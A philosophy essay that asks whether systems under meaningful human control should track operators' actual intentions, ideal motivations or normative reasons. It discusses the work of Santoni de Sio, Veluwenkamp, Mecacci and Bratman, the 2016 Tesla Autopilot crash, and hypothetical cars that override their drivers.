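# Should a System under Meaningful Human Control Track What Its Operators Actually Want or What They Ideally Would Want?

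## What the tracking condition says and what it leaves open

Meaningful human control is control over an automated system that leaves people morally responsible for what the system does. The term comes from diplomacy about autonomous weapons, but philosophers and engineers now also apply it to cars, medical software and AI agents. Many of them start from a philosophical account that says a system is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour follows, or "tracks", the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The account does not settle what the system should track when those people are wrong about their reasons. It could track what they actually want, mistakes included, or what they would want if they had better information and reasoned well, or the facts that bear on what they ought to do.

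Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, gives an example in which the reasons that explain an action differ from the reasons that count in favor of it. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it is going to rain and does not want to get wet. In fact it is not going to rain, so the facts give her no reason to take the umbrella, and Veluwenkamp holds that she even has a reason to leave it at home. Suppose we add to his example an automated assistant that packs Alida's bag every morning and has access to a better forecast than hers. Should it pack the umbrella?

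### From weapons to a general requirement

The account of control that raises the question began with weapons that, once launched, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, list three objections that critics had made to such weapons. The first is that robots of the near future would be unable to make distinctions that the laws of war require, such as between combatants and civilians. The second is that it is wrong in principle to let a machine make life-and-death decisions. The third is that it might be hard or impossible to hold anyone responsible after a war crime or a fatal accident, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The British organisation Article 36 condensed these worries into the principle that people, not computers, should keep control of, and moral responsibility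 for, decisions about lethal force.

Scholars and policy-makers widely supported the principle, but they had no detailed theory of what it meant and so could not say which laws or designs would satisfy it. Diplomats still use the phrase. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed in November 2026 to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument and left its legal form open. The International Committee of the Red Cross responded by repeating its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

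Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that it is enough to keep a person "in the loop" who can approve the system's recommendations or stop it. That person may do nothing but press a button when a light goes on, or may be able to influence some part of the process but not the part that matters morally. They may also misjudge what the system can do, or be psychologically unable to respond in time. Veluwenkamp adds the case of an operator who must accept or reject recommendations without the information needed to assess them. She cannot judge when to intervene, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for intervening or failing to. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points to systems that work at a pace and scale no supervisor can match.

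Presence is also unnecessary on the 2018 account. A commander can control an outcome from a distance in space and time, through layers of intervening technology, provided that the technology stands in the right relation to her reasons. Because control on this account depends on how a system's behaviour relates to human reasons, it is not specific to warfare, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later applied it to automated driving. Kozlovski lists later applications to surgical robots, diagnostic algorithms and smart homes. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) applies the same two conditions to scientists who rely on machine learning, and *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) applies them to authors who write with generative AI.

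### Guidance control and the idea of tracking

The tracking relation comes from the philosophy of free will, where philosophers have long asked which kind of control makes a person responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the theory of guidance control that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. A person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism that leads to it, such as her deliberation, meets two requirements.

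The mechanism must be at least moderately responsive to reasons. It must enable the person to recognise strong reasons to act or to hold back, and to act on them, in a wide enough range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may see that a person in the street needs help and still be unable to go out, so his mechanism fails this requirement. The mechanism must also be the person's own, meaning that she has taken responsibility for it. She sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her morally because of them. Brainwashing defeats this requirement even when the resulting behaviour responds well to reasons. By contrast, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because she knew what sort of procedure she was relying on.

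Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the mechanism include artefacts. If a drone is part of the means by which a commander decides and acts, the drone also has to respond to reasons, and somebody has to have the same relation to the whole arrangement that a responsible person has to her own deliberation. These extended requirements are the tracking condition and the tracing condition, respectively.

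To make "responding to reasons" more exact, they borrow from Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the fact it is about, meaning that the person would not believe it if it were false and would believe it if it were true. Suppose a man is watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final. While he is making coffee, rain stops play and the broadcaster puts on last year's final between the same two players. He returns, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that Federer has won this year's title. Later the match resumes and Federer does win. The man's belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but it was not knowledge, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

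The two conditionals in Nozick's theory are subjunctive. They concern what would happen if things were otherwise, so a record of correct answers does not establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and sorted new pictures without error. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background and the husky pictures did not, and the classifier was tracking the snow rather than the animal. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, but nobody could tell this from its answers as long as wolves and snow appeared together.

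Researchers can test this. *CARE-Drive* (2026) presents a framework for evaluating vision-language models in automated driving. Because these models expose no intermediate steps to compare with human reasons, the framework examines their behaviour from outside and tests whether their decisions respond systematically to reasons that the testers have made explicit.

### The two conditions

In the 2018 formulation, the tracking condition requires a decision-making system under meaningful human control to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the final effect. The system has to track both the relevant facts in its environment and the relevant reasons of people. For example, a weapon must register children at the target if and only if they are there, and its behavior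 must change when what the commander has moral reason to do changes. A drone that detected every child and attacked regardless would fail the condition, and so would a drone built to spare children that could not tell them from soldiers.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not exclude systems with probabilistic outputs, so someone has to decide how reliable a system must be to count as tracking for a given purpose. Whether a device tracks a fact can also depend on what its users know. In one of their footnotes, a cockpit gauge always shows ten per cent more fuel than the tank holds. It tracks the fuel level for the old crew, who know about the error, but not for a new crew who haven't been told.

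The condition requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose. A system may at times disregard its operator, the person who deploys, directs or supervises it, and still satisfy the condition because it sufficiently tracks the reasons of designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want this decided case by case. They suggest that an automated car should obey all the public authority's traffic rules and perhaps some unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. Considering more people's reasons does not solve Alida's problem, though. Legislators can misjudge the facts as badly as she does, and then it is just as unclear whether the car should follow what they intended or what they would have intended had they known more.

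The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The word "tracing" comes from cases like that of the drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. The condition is not met if the two kinds of understanding are split between people, as when a weapon's programmers know its limits exactly but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

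### What is a reason?

The word "reason" is still undefined, and the 2018 paper uses it in more than one way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include both the mental states of human agents and features of the external world among the things a mechanism must respond to. In one passage, the commander's moral reasons change because the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, not children. In that case, the reasons seem to change with the facts. But they also count a weapon as tracking its commander's reasons when she knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, and in that case the reasons can only be her own aims.

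Later writers have kept this breadth. Kozlovski notes that the literature uses "moral reason" as a placeholder for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values, and defends the practice as keeping the framework flexible across different designs. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes tracking as recognising and executing "human moral intentions", which seems to favour what people actually have in mind, but it also says that the design must reflect relevant principles, norms and values. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) hold that the substance of meaningful control depends entirely on which reasons, and whose, a system ought to track, and say that the original framework leaves this open.

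Veluwenkamp divides the question using a standard distinction in the philosophy of action, between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acts. On Donald Davidson's influential analysis, it is a pair of mental states, a belief and a desire, that together cause the action and make sense of it. Alida's motivating reason is her belief that it will rain and her desire not to get wet. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it motivates anyone. Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts. In one of Veluwenkamp's examples, a grandmother's illness gives her grandchild a reason to go and see her in hospital, even if the grandchild doesn't know that she is ill.

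When all goes well, the two kinds of reason coincide, and the fact that counts in favour of an action is also what the person believes and acts on. For example, someone plays padel because she correctly believes it is healthy. The distinction between them does not depend on how closely a reason is tied to a particular movement of the system. A driver can be right or wrong both about turning the wheel now and about the career for which she is driving home early.

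A system could also track ideal motivations, which lie between a person's actual motivations and the facts. Actual motivations are the desires, plans and intentions that someone has now, including any errors they contain. Ideal motivations are those the person would have under specified better conditions, typically full information and sound reasoning. Veluwenkamp holds that systems should track normative reasons, understood as facts. Reasons internalists, however, hold that what a person has reason to do always depends on her motivations, and some of them think the relevant motivations are ideal ones. If they are right, Veluwenkamp writes in a footnote, the tracking condition should refer to ideal motivations, and it would still be a mistake to track actual ones.

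### One condition in three versions

Nozick's pair of conditionals makes it possible to set the candidates side by side. For any action open to the system:

1. If the operator's actual motivations favoured the action, the system would do it; if they did not, the system would not.
2. If the operator's normative reasons favoured the action, the system would do it; if they did not, the system would not.
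3. If the operator's ideal motivations favoured the action, the system would do it; if they did not, the system would not.

Each version has the form F □→ D and ¬F □→ ¬D, where F means "the target favours it", D means "the system does it" and □→ is the subjunctive conditional. Only the meaning of F changes between versions. "Favours" here means favours on balance, which is a simplification. Kozlovski argues that reasons sometimes fail to single out one best option, and in such a case the second conditional, taken literally, would stop the system from doing anything.

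The three versions of the condition require the same thing when an operator makes no mistakes, so a designer who could count on such operators would not need to choose between them. If an operator is right about every relevant fact, gives each fact the weight it deserves, and is moved accordingly, then her actual motivations favour an action exactly when her normative reasons do. Her ideal motivations favour the same actions, provided that idealisation only removes errors, because she has none to remove.

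The agreement has to hold in all the circumstances that the conditionals cover, not just the actual one. If Alida expects rain and it rains, an assistant that copies her intentions and an assistant that follows the weather will both pack the umbrella. If she expects rain but it stays dry, the first assistant will still pack the umbrella and the second will leave it behind. As long as operators are usually right, we can't tell from a system's ordinary record which of the three targets it tracks, because the difference appears only when somebody makes a mistake.

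Veluwenkamp distinguishes two ways of being mistaken about one's reasons: being wrong about the facts and being wrong about what matters. Alida makes a non-normative mistake if she is wrong about the weather, and a normative mistake if she fails to see that rain is a reason to take an umbrella. He says that in both cases she has a motivating reason without a normative one. That fits the first case better than the second, where she overlooks a reason that exists. His second case needs the reverse error, in which she treats something as a reason when it isn't one.

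The two mistakes divide the three versions differently, as a second story about Alida shows. She knows that it will pour, and she is carrying the only copy of a colleague's manuscript in an open bag. She doesn't care whether she gets wet or whether the manuscript survives, so she intends to leave her umbrella at home. We can assume, as most people would, that the likely ruin of the manuscript is a reason to take the umbrella.

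| Case | Her actual intention | Her ideal motivations | Her normative reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| She expects rain, and it rains | Take it | Take it | Take it |
| She expects rain, and it stays dry | Take it | Leave it | Leave it |
| She knows it will rain and does not care about the manuscript | Leave it | Depends on the idealisation | Take it |

In the middle row the error is about a fact, and correcting it hardly requires a theory of ideal motivations. Alida intends to take the umbrella because she wants to stay dry, and that wish is also an actual motivation. An assistant could combine her wish with the weather forecast and leave the umbrella at home. Since the tracking condition already requires a system to respond to facts in its environment, the 2018 account can handle many factual mistakes while accepting people's ends as they are. But it would have to give up the idea that a system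 tracks someone's reasons by carrying out her latest intention.

No forecast helps with the last row, because Alida has the facts right. Her ideal motivations give no definite answer until someone specifies the ideal conditions. If those conditions supply only information and consistent reasoning, Alida may remain indifferent to her colleague's work, and an assistant that tracks her ideal motivations will then leave the umbrella behind. If they also include a proper appreciation of what is worth caring about, she will want to take the umbrella, but whoever specifies the conditions has already had to decide that the manuscript matters.

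## The case for tracking actual intentions and plans

A designer who does not want to decide on Alida's behalf whether the manuscript matters can build the assistant to follow what she actually intends. This can include much more than her immediate aim, because people intend many things at once, and most of what they intend reaches well beyond the movement they are making now. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, developed this idea for dual-mode cars, which a driver can steer by hand or leave to an autopilot. They describe what the car should respond to as intentions, plans and norms that people in fact hold. Their paper supplies most of what a defender of actual motivations needs, although they were not choosing between actual and ideal motivations, a question that Veluwenkamp raised three years later.

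### Intentions at several distances from the action

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio start from the traffic psychologist John Michon's 1985 division of the driver's task into three levels. At the strategical level she plans the trip, at the tactical level she performs manoeuvres such as turning at a junction, and at the operational level she steers and brakes. Each level constrains the one below it. As a theory of control, the model implies that a car is under someone's control to the extent that it responds to her plans, manoeuvres or operations. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this is too weak a condition. Steering software would count as having operational control, although nobody can hold software responsible for a crash. A person who had merely picked a destination would count as controlling a process that she neither understood nor influenced.

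For a better account of the human side, they turned to the philosophy of action. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gave them the idea that intentions stand at different distances from action. A person can open a door intentionally, enter a flat with the intention of stealing, or intend to go to the cinema tonight without having done anything yet. Anscombe also held that we use the concept of intention to make sense of what people do, since physics better explains how their limbs move. On this view, a driver's plan to go home can make sense of a turn that her self-steering car made. If her intention had to work through her own muscles, the car could never carry out anything she intended.

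One movement can have many such explanations, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, following Davidson, call the accordion effect. For example, a car steers right because the driver wants to leave the motorway. She wants to leave it because she is going home, and she is going home because she wants an early night and a good day at work tomorrow.

Michael Bratman explained why people form the more distant intentions. "We are planning creatures", he wrote in *Two Faces of Intention*. People cannot deliberate afresh at every moment, and they have to coordinate with others and with themselves at later times, so they settle some questions in advance. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives the example of his intention to fly back to San Francisco on a Sunday evening, which leaves open how he will get to the airport. He also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules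 out an afternoon limousine before he compares any options. He then weighs speed and convenience against cost to choose between a cab and a bus after the meeting. He says that earlier plans act as a "filter of admissibility" on later choices.

Joseph Raz suggested in 1975 that rules and norms can also be reasons, because they structure more immediate intentions much as plans do. The series can then include reasons from outside one person's mind, such as a traffic law, which is further removed from immediate intentions than a driver's plan for the evening.

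### The proximity scale

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange all these reasons on a single proximity scale. The reasons closest to what the system does, such as the intention to brake or steer left, are at one end. Plans are further along, and the norms and values of a society are beyond them. A reason's place depends partly on time and partly on complexity. The intention to brake comes just before the braking and does not normally divide into smaller intentions, while the plan to drive home comes earlier and includes many turns and changes of speed. The more distant, or distal, reasons affect what the car does only through more proximal ones.

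The scale is continuous, and only the order matters. Someone on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars away from a crater waits about 14 minutes for it to respond. Her intention to steer is still more proximal than her plan for the day's route, because the delay shifts both by the same amount.

Drivers typically hold the more proximal reasons, while governments express more distal ones in laws and regulations that constrain what drivers plan. A person can also hold a distal reason without a proximal one. A train passenger, for example, intends to reach a certain town by a certain time but has no intention about speed or track. Users of automated systems are often in the same position, so a system that responded only to proximal intentions would have very little to respond to.

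### The 2016 Tesla crash

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S in Autopilot mode hit a lorry's trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. According to EHS Today (2017), he had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he spent on Autopilot.

Neither he nor the car braked before the impact. Automotive Fleet's *Driver in Tesla Autopilot Crash Ignored Vehicle Warnings* (2017) reports that the car had warned him seven times to put his hands back on the wheel. None of those warnings was about the lorry. Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007*, the US road-safety regulator's inquiry, found that the emergency braking system gave no warning of the collision. The federal accident investigators blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which they attributed to overreliance on automation.

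Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ask which of the driver's reasons the car was following. It followed his proximal intentions well. It would have slowed if he had braked and turned if he had steered, and when he let go of the controls it kept driving by itself. They accept responsiveness to proximal intentions as a standard for an old car without automation. But the driver also intended to reach his destination safely, which included not hitting another vehicle. Letting go of the controls conflicted with that standing intention, and the engineers had given the car no way to detect the conflict.

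Just before the crash, the car's sensors did not recognise the lorry. Earlier, the car did not detect that the driver was in no position to step in, so it did not try to keep him safe in another way, such as by slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane after he failed to respond to its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this a control gap, because the driver had stopped carrying out his general intention himself and the car could not reliably carry it out for him. They conclude that better automation can increase human control if it makes a system more responsive to the relevant human reasons.

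The crash is good evidence that a car should respond to more than its driver's latest movement, but it does not help us choose between actual and ideal motivations. We can tell that the driver actually wanted to survive the trip without imagining a wiser version of him. A car that tracked his ideal motivations, or simply the facts that counted in favour of braking, would also have needed to detect the lorry.

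### Two rules, and two drivers in the fog

To show how an engineer might use the scale, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a small algorithm, which in slightly different words runs:

1. Act on a reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that pass, act on the most proximal.

The first rule is much like Bratman's filter, except that the filtering reasons may be other people's. The second rule keeps the car's behaviour as close as possible to what the driver is currently trying to do. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present this as one policy among several. They say it favours safety and social rules over individual freedom, and that a different algorithm could give more weight to some proximal reasons and leave users with more control.

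They illustrate it with two stories. In the first, Lucy is driving home on a winter night in dense fog. She dislikes technology and won't use her car's autopilot. Near a dark alley, the car starts to beep, cuts the engine and swerves gently around a smoking wreck she had not seen. She then pulls over in a safe spot to check what has happened.

Lucy's wish to drive by hand passes the filter because it conflicts with no more distal reason. If the government had banned manual driving as unsafe, the ban would have been such a reason, and the car would have kept the autopilot on. Her intention to continue straight ahead fails because it conflicts with her plan to get home safely. The two conflict only because there is a wreck in the lane that Lucy doesn't know about. The car needs both her plan and its own sensors to detect this conflict, but it doesn't need to appeal to any desire she lacks.

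John lives near Lucy and reaches the same spot with his car on autopilot after a long day at work. He knows he has a duty to stop and offer help, but he doesn't feel like it. When the car begins to pull over, he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The steering wheel goes loose, the pedals stop working, and the car parks itself, turns on its hazard lights and places an emergency call. A voice tells him to put on his safety vest and go and help, and he gets out.

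In John's case the algorithm excludes more. Accelerating conflicts with the legal duty to rescue, and so does his general plan to go home, at least if he means to go without stopping. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place the duty further along the scale than either, so the car acts on the duty. They add that they are not campaigning for cars that enforce this duty. They consider the choice of which reasons a car should track a normative question, on which reasonable people may disagree.

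Perhaps no machine can recognise reasons and the conflicts between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the "system" includes people and infrastructure as well as the device, so human operators or clever design may make it responsive to reasons. That reply is fair for a traffic light, which makes cars respond to a planner's reasons without interpreting anything. It helps less with John, whose car has to distinguish an accident from a parked vehicle, and a refusal to help from an attempt to find a safer place to stop.

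### Lorries and smart homes

Other writers on meaningful human control use the word "reason" in the same way. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2018), in *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning*, use it for "any factor that can motivate and explain human behavior", including intentions, which they treat as proximal reasons, and plans, which they treat as distal ones. Umbrello (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control over Smart Home Systems*, defines reasons as whatever prompts and displays human behaviour, such as objectives and strategies, and elsewhere refers simply to intentions. He counts the intention to change the temperature as a proximal reason, and plans to save energy or comply with privacy law as distal ones. He also says that a system's behaviour should vary with people's "(moral) reasoning". Veluwenkamp objects that people can reason badly.

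A fictional case from Calvert and colleagues shows how the view applies when several people's plans interact. In a lorry platoon, the leading driver sets the course and software makes the other lorries follow, with gaps as short as 0.3 seconds. The platoon in this case has to deliver cargo to the port of Rotterdam. The leading driver has had bad experiences with the signposted exit and intends to take the next one, but he tells nobody because he fears losing face. A few of the drivers behind him notice in time, seize the wheel and take the signposted exit. The rest follow him and end up stranded in a provincial town. Their boss fires them because each had a working steering wheel.

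Calvert and colleagues think the boss has the wrong idea of control. The following lorries responded to their drivers' proximal intentions, since they would turn if someone turned the wheel, but they did not respond to the drivers' plan to reach the port by the correct exit. More surprisingly, Calvert and colleagues think this was also true of the lorries whose drivers took the correct exit. Those drivers were lucky, because if they had missed the moment to steer, their lorries would have carried them past the exit against their plan. This is the subjunctive test again, and it shows that a defender of tracking actual motivations can still set a demanding standard for control.

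As a remedy, Calvert and colleagues propose letting the leading driver control each lorry only as long as his reasons are compatible with those of the driver inside it. When they stop being compatible, the lorry switches to its own driver's plan. Under this rule, the following lorries in the story would have left the motorway without anyone steering them.

Such a broad notion of reasons would make tracking too easy without the subjunctive test. In Umbrello's example, Mary's digital assistant orders three times as much broccoli as usual. Her recent purchases could explain the order, or the diet plan she entered in a fitness app could. People have so many habits and plans that nearly any purchase will fit one of them. Whether the assistant tracks her diet plan depends on whether it would have ordered less broccoli if she had given up the diet.

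### Correction without an ideal operator

An obvious objection to tracking actual motivations is that it would make machines repeat people's mistakes. The cases above contain two replies, though neither was presented as one.

Lucy's case supplies one of them. Her own distal plan corrects a momentary intention, much as Alida's wish to stay dry, combined with the forecast, settles what to do with the umbrella. Here, one could equally describe the swerve as what Lucy would have wanted with full information, but the car derives it from a plan she actually has. If she were a stunt driver on a closed film set and planned to hit the wreck, the same method would let her hit it. Because the correction relies on her own aims, the designer does not need to decide which aims a better-informed Lucy would have.

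Bratman's work suggests another reason to track actual plans. He imagines that he has decided to go to the theatre and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. If he reconsidered, he might reasonably change his mind. But reconsidering takes time and can upset other arrangements, so it may also be reasonable for him to go in as planned. An automated assistant that kept replacing its owner's plans with whatever she would choose on the latest information could be a nuisance to her and to everyone who had relied on those plans. A defender of ideal motivations can answer that a well-informed person would take these drawbacks into account. The argument therefore applies to an assistant that reopens every question whenever it learns something, but not to more careful forms of idealisation.

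The other reply is that other people's actual reasons can correct the operator's. Legislators do this in John's case, and in the redesigned platoon the drivers behind the leader do it, since their plans limit what he can make their lorries do. Umbrello, following Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, treats legal and social norms as reflecting the intentions of companies, states and other bodies larger than an individual. If that is right, a smart camera that complies with privacy law against its owner's wishes still tracks reasons that people actually have, and the engineer can read the law without working out what an ideally considerate owner would want.

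### Who controls John's car?

Lucy's car overrides one of her intentions in order to carry out another, so she plausibly remains in control. John's car, however, overrides both his attempt to accelerate and his plan for the evening, so it is unclear whether the car is under his control or the legislator's.

The conditionals of the tracking condition help to answer this. If the law stays the same, the car stops whether John is eager to help, reluctant or convinced that he owes the victims nothing. If John stays the same but the law no longer includes the duty, the algorithm makes the car take him home. At the moment that matters, the car's behaviour varies with the legislator's reasons and not with John's. John does believe that he ought to stop, but the car isn't following his better judgement, because it would have stopped without that belief. Its behaviour matches his belief by coincidence,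 like the wolf classifier's correct answers.

On this account, the legislator controls whether the car stops at the wreck, and John controls what the law leaves open, such as where he is going and whether to use the autopilot. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio can accept this, since they allow that a society or a state may have meaningful control of a system. But it would be misleading to present this as respecting what the operator actually wants, because the law corrects the car's behaviour without changing John's motivations.

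It is also unclear whether the car follows anyone's actual motivations here. No legislator had an intention about this wreck, just as the train passenger has none about the track. That does no harm as long as the general rule fits the case. But if a car stopped at this spot would block the ambulance, the law as written would still require John's car to stop, though the people who passed it presumably wanted victims to get help. An engineer who follows their purpose has to ask what they would have wanted in a situation they did not foresee. This is again a question about ideal motivations, now the legislators' rather than the operator's.

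### Where correction stops

The algorithm tests each reason only against more distal ones, so the most distal relevant reason always passes, whatever its content. If no law requires John to stop and the designers have not built in a social norm that does, his plan to go home is the most distal relevant reason, and the car drives past the wreck. John knows he ought to help, but this makes no difference because he has not formed an intention or plan to do so.

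The algorithm may even suppress a change for the better. Suppose again that no law applies, and that John sees the wreck and suddenly wants to help. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat pulling over as contrary to his plan to go home. The plan is more distal, so the car overrides his impulse and takes him home.

A natural reply is that John has changed his plan. Bratman says that prior intentions are not irrevocable, and *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sketches an artificial planner that can reconsider its plans. The planner has a filter that removes options incompatible with its existing plans, and an override that specifies when to reopen a plan and weigh it against the new option. The override must be sensitive enough to catch important changes, but not so sensitive that the plans no longer save any deliberation.

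The two-rule algorithm has no override, so the car cannot distinguish a change of mind from a lapse when both produce the same pressure on a pedal. An override would let John stop, but somebody would have to list the events that reopen a plan. If the designers list injured people because they matter, the designers are no longer relying only on what John wants. John could write the list himself, but it would then be another of his plans and might be as mistaken as the others.

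The limit matters less for factual mistakes, which a further aim can often correct. The leading driver in the platoon wanted to skip the exit, but he also had a cargo to deliver on time, and a lorry with good route data could have detected that the detour would make the delivery late. But the method does not help with Alida's manuscript, a commander who plans an unlawful attack where no law restrains the weapon, or a gambler whose settled plan is to keep gambling. It also gives no answer when two aims conflict and neither is more distal, and it may not be possible to rank reasons on one scale at all.

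Bratman does not treat plans as final either. He holds that prior intentions do not provide reasons in the basic way that desires and beliefs do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that if they did, an irrational decision could create a new reason in its own favour and so tip the balance towards carrying it out. For Bratman, plans have force because planning helps, over time, to satisfy a person's rational desires. A system that treats its operator's most distal plan as final gives that plan more authority than he does. His appeal to rational desires also leaves out some of what people actually want.

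## The case for tracking normative reasons instead

Veluwenkamp thinks that plans are the wrong kind of thing for a system to track, however carefully a designer ranks them. In the first half of his 2022 paper, he argues that the tracking condition should refer to normative reasons, the considerations that actually count for or against an action. The gambler whose settled plan is to keep gambling has normative reasons to stop, even if none of his plans reflects them.

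### Why intentions and values are not reasons

Veluwenkamp objects that the intentions, plans, goals, norms and values on the proximity scale are not, strictly speaking, reasons. Suppose a driver intends to leave the motorway at the next exit. The fact that the exit leads to her home counts in favour of leaving, so it is a normative reason, but her intention doesn't count in favour. Her motivating reason is her belief that the exit leads home, together with her desire to get there, and she formed her intention because of them. If the road beyond the exit is closed, she still has the intention and the motivating reason, but she no longer has the normative reason.

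Veluwenkamp thinks that goals, norms and values help to explain meaningful human control only through their relation to reasons, so he prefers to discuss reasons directly. The distinction matters, he argues, because engineers have to know what to connect the system to. People form intentions that don't serve their goals, and plans that conflict with their reasons, so a car's behavior will sometimes depend on which of these it follows.

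A person's intentions are often the best evidence a machine has of what she has reason to do, and someone who likes the broader usage could cite this in its defense. But the snow in the photographs was also good evidence of wolves, and a system that responds only to evidence of a reason will go wrong whenever that evidence is misleading.

Veluwenkamp keeps the proximity scale but applies it to normative reasons. Both motivating and normative reasons occur at every distance on the scale. One of the writers he criticises had suggested to him that proximal reasons might be the motivating ones and distal reasons the normative ones, an appealing idea because laws and moral norms are at the distal end. In the 2016 crash, however, the lorry across the road was an immediate normative reason to brake, and neither the driver nor the car responded to it. At the distal end, the driver who goes home early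 is motivated by the belief that sleep will improve her work, and she may be wrong. Veluwenkamp concludes that designers should work with both proximal and distal normative reasons.

### The argument from addiction and hypnosis

His main argument comes from theories of what makes a person responsible. In numbered steps, it runs:

1. The account of meaningful human control as responsiveness to reasons gets part of its plausibility from theories that explain individual responsibility in the same way.
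2. It should therefore require responsiveness to the same kind of reasons as those theories do.
3. Those theories excuse people who act under hypnosis or from irresistible addictive desires, because such people lack control.
4. Such people still act on motivating reasons. An addict wants a temporary high and believes that the drug will produce it.
5. So their lack of control cannot be a failure to respond to motivating reasons. They fail to respond to the good reasons they have, such as the better life and the friends they would have if they stopped.
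6. The theories of individual responsibility therefore concern normative reasons, and the tracking condition should too.

The first step fits the 2018 paper fairly well, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rely on the comparison with excused people. They list drug addiction among the excusing factors, and they compare a system that fails to track with a person acting under potent drugs or a phobia, whose mind causes the behaviour without rationally controlling it. They take no side, however, in the general debate about responsibility, and they call Fischer and Ravizza's theory a promising starting point "whatever its merits as a theory of responsibility". Veluwenkamp allows that someone could give up the comparison and define tracking by motivating reasons, but would then have to support that definition in some other way.

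The fifth step overlooks another explanation. Many addicts want to stop, and their behaviour conflicts with their own plans and values. A defender of actual motivations can say that such an addict lacks control because she responds to a craving and not to her more distal plan to give up the drug. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's first rule would exclude the craving for the same reason. On this explanation, we can excuse her without appealing to normative reasons.

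Susan Wolf's *Freedom within Reason* (1990), one of the books Veluwenkamp relies on, contains material for an answer. In *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, a review of the book, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) explain that Wolf first considers the Real Self View, which holds people responsible if they can govern their actions by their will and their will by what they value. This explains why we excuse kleptomaniacs and people under hypnosis. But the view has trouble with people whose values come from psychological conditioning, a severely deprived childhood or pervasive insanity, because we doubt that they are responsible even when they do exactly what they value.

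These people are a better example in support of tracking normative reasons than an addict who wishes she could stop. They have no better plan of their own that they fail to follow, so the fault must lie in how their values relate to something outside their motivations.

### What Fischer and Ravizza require

Veluwenkamp admits that Fischer and Ravizza are less explicit than Wolf, but he thinks they must mean normative reasons. We can check this against the definitions in their 1998 book, which Todd and Tognazzini set out in *A Problem for Guidance Control* (2008). Guidance control requires moderate responsiveness, which combines regular receptivity to reasons, at least some of them moral, with weak reactivity to reasons.

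Receptivity requires that there are possible scenarios in which the same kind of mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises that reason. These scenarios must also form an understandable pattern. Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50, and would have recognised a price of $5 million, but not $6 million, as sufficient reason not to buy it. Her pattern of recognition makes no sense, and Todd and Tognazzini say that unless she can explain it, we should conclude that she is not responsible for the purchase.

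Reactivity means acting on the reasons one recognises. It requires only one scenario in which the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza think one scenario suffices because reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Many commentators have rejected this claim, and Fischer later argued that the theory could survive without it. But the difference between the requirements for recognition and reactivity was deliberate. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza say that the demands on recognising reasons are more stringent than those on reacting to them.

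The definitions of receptivity support Veluwenkamp's view that the reasons involved are normative. Todd and Tognazzini explain receptivity as the ability to recognise that facts about a situation count for or against a course of action. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, calls it the ability to recognise "the reasons that exist". Someone can overlook a reason of this sort, so it makes sense to ask whether she recognises it. Asking the same about her motivating reason would make little sense, because she is already acting on it.

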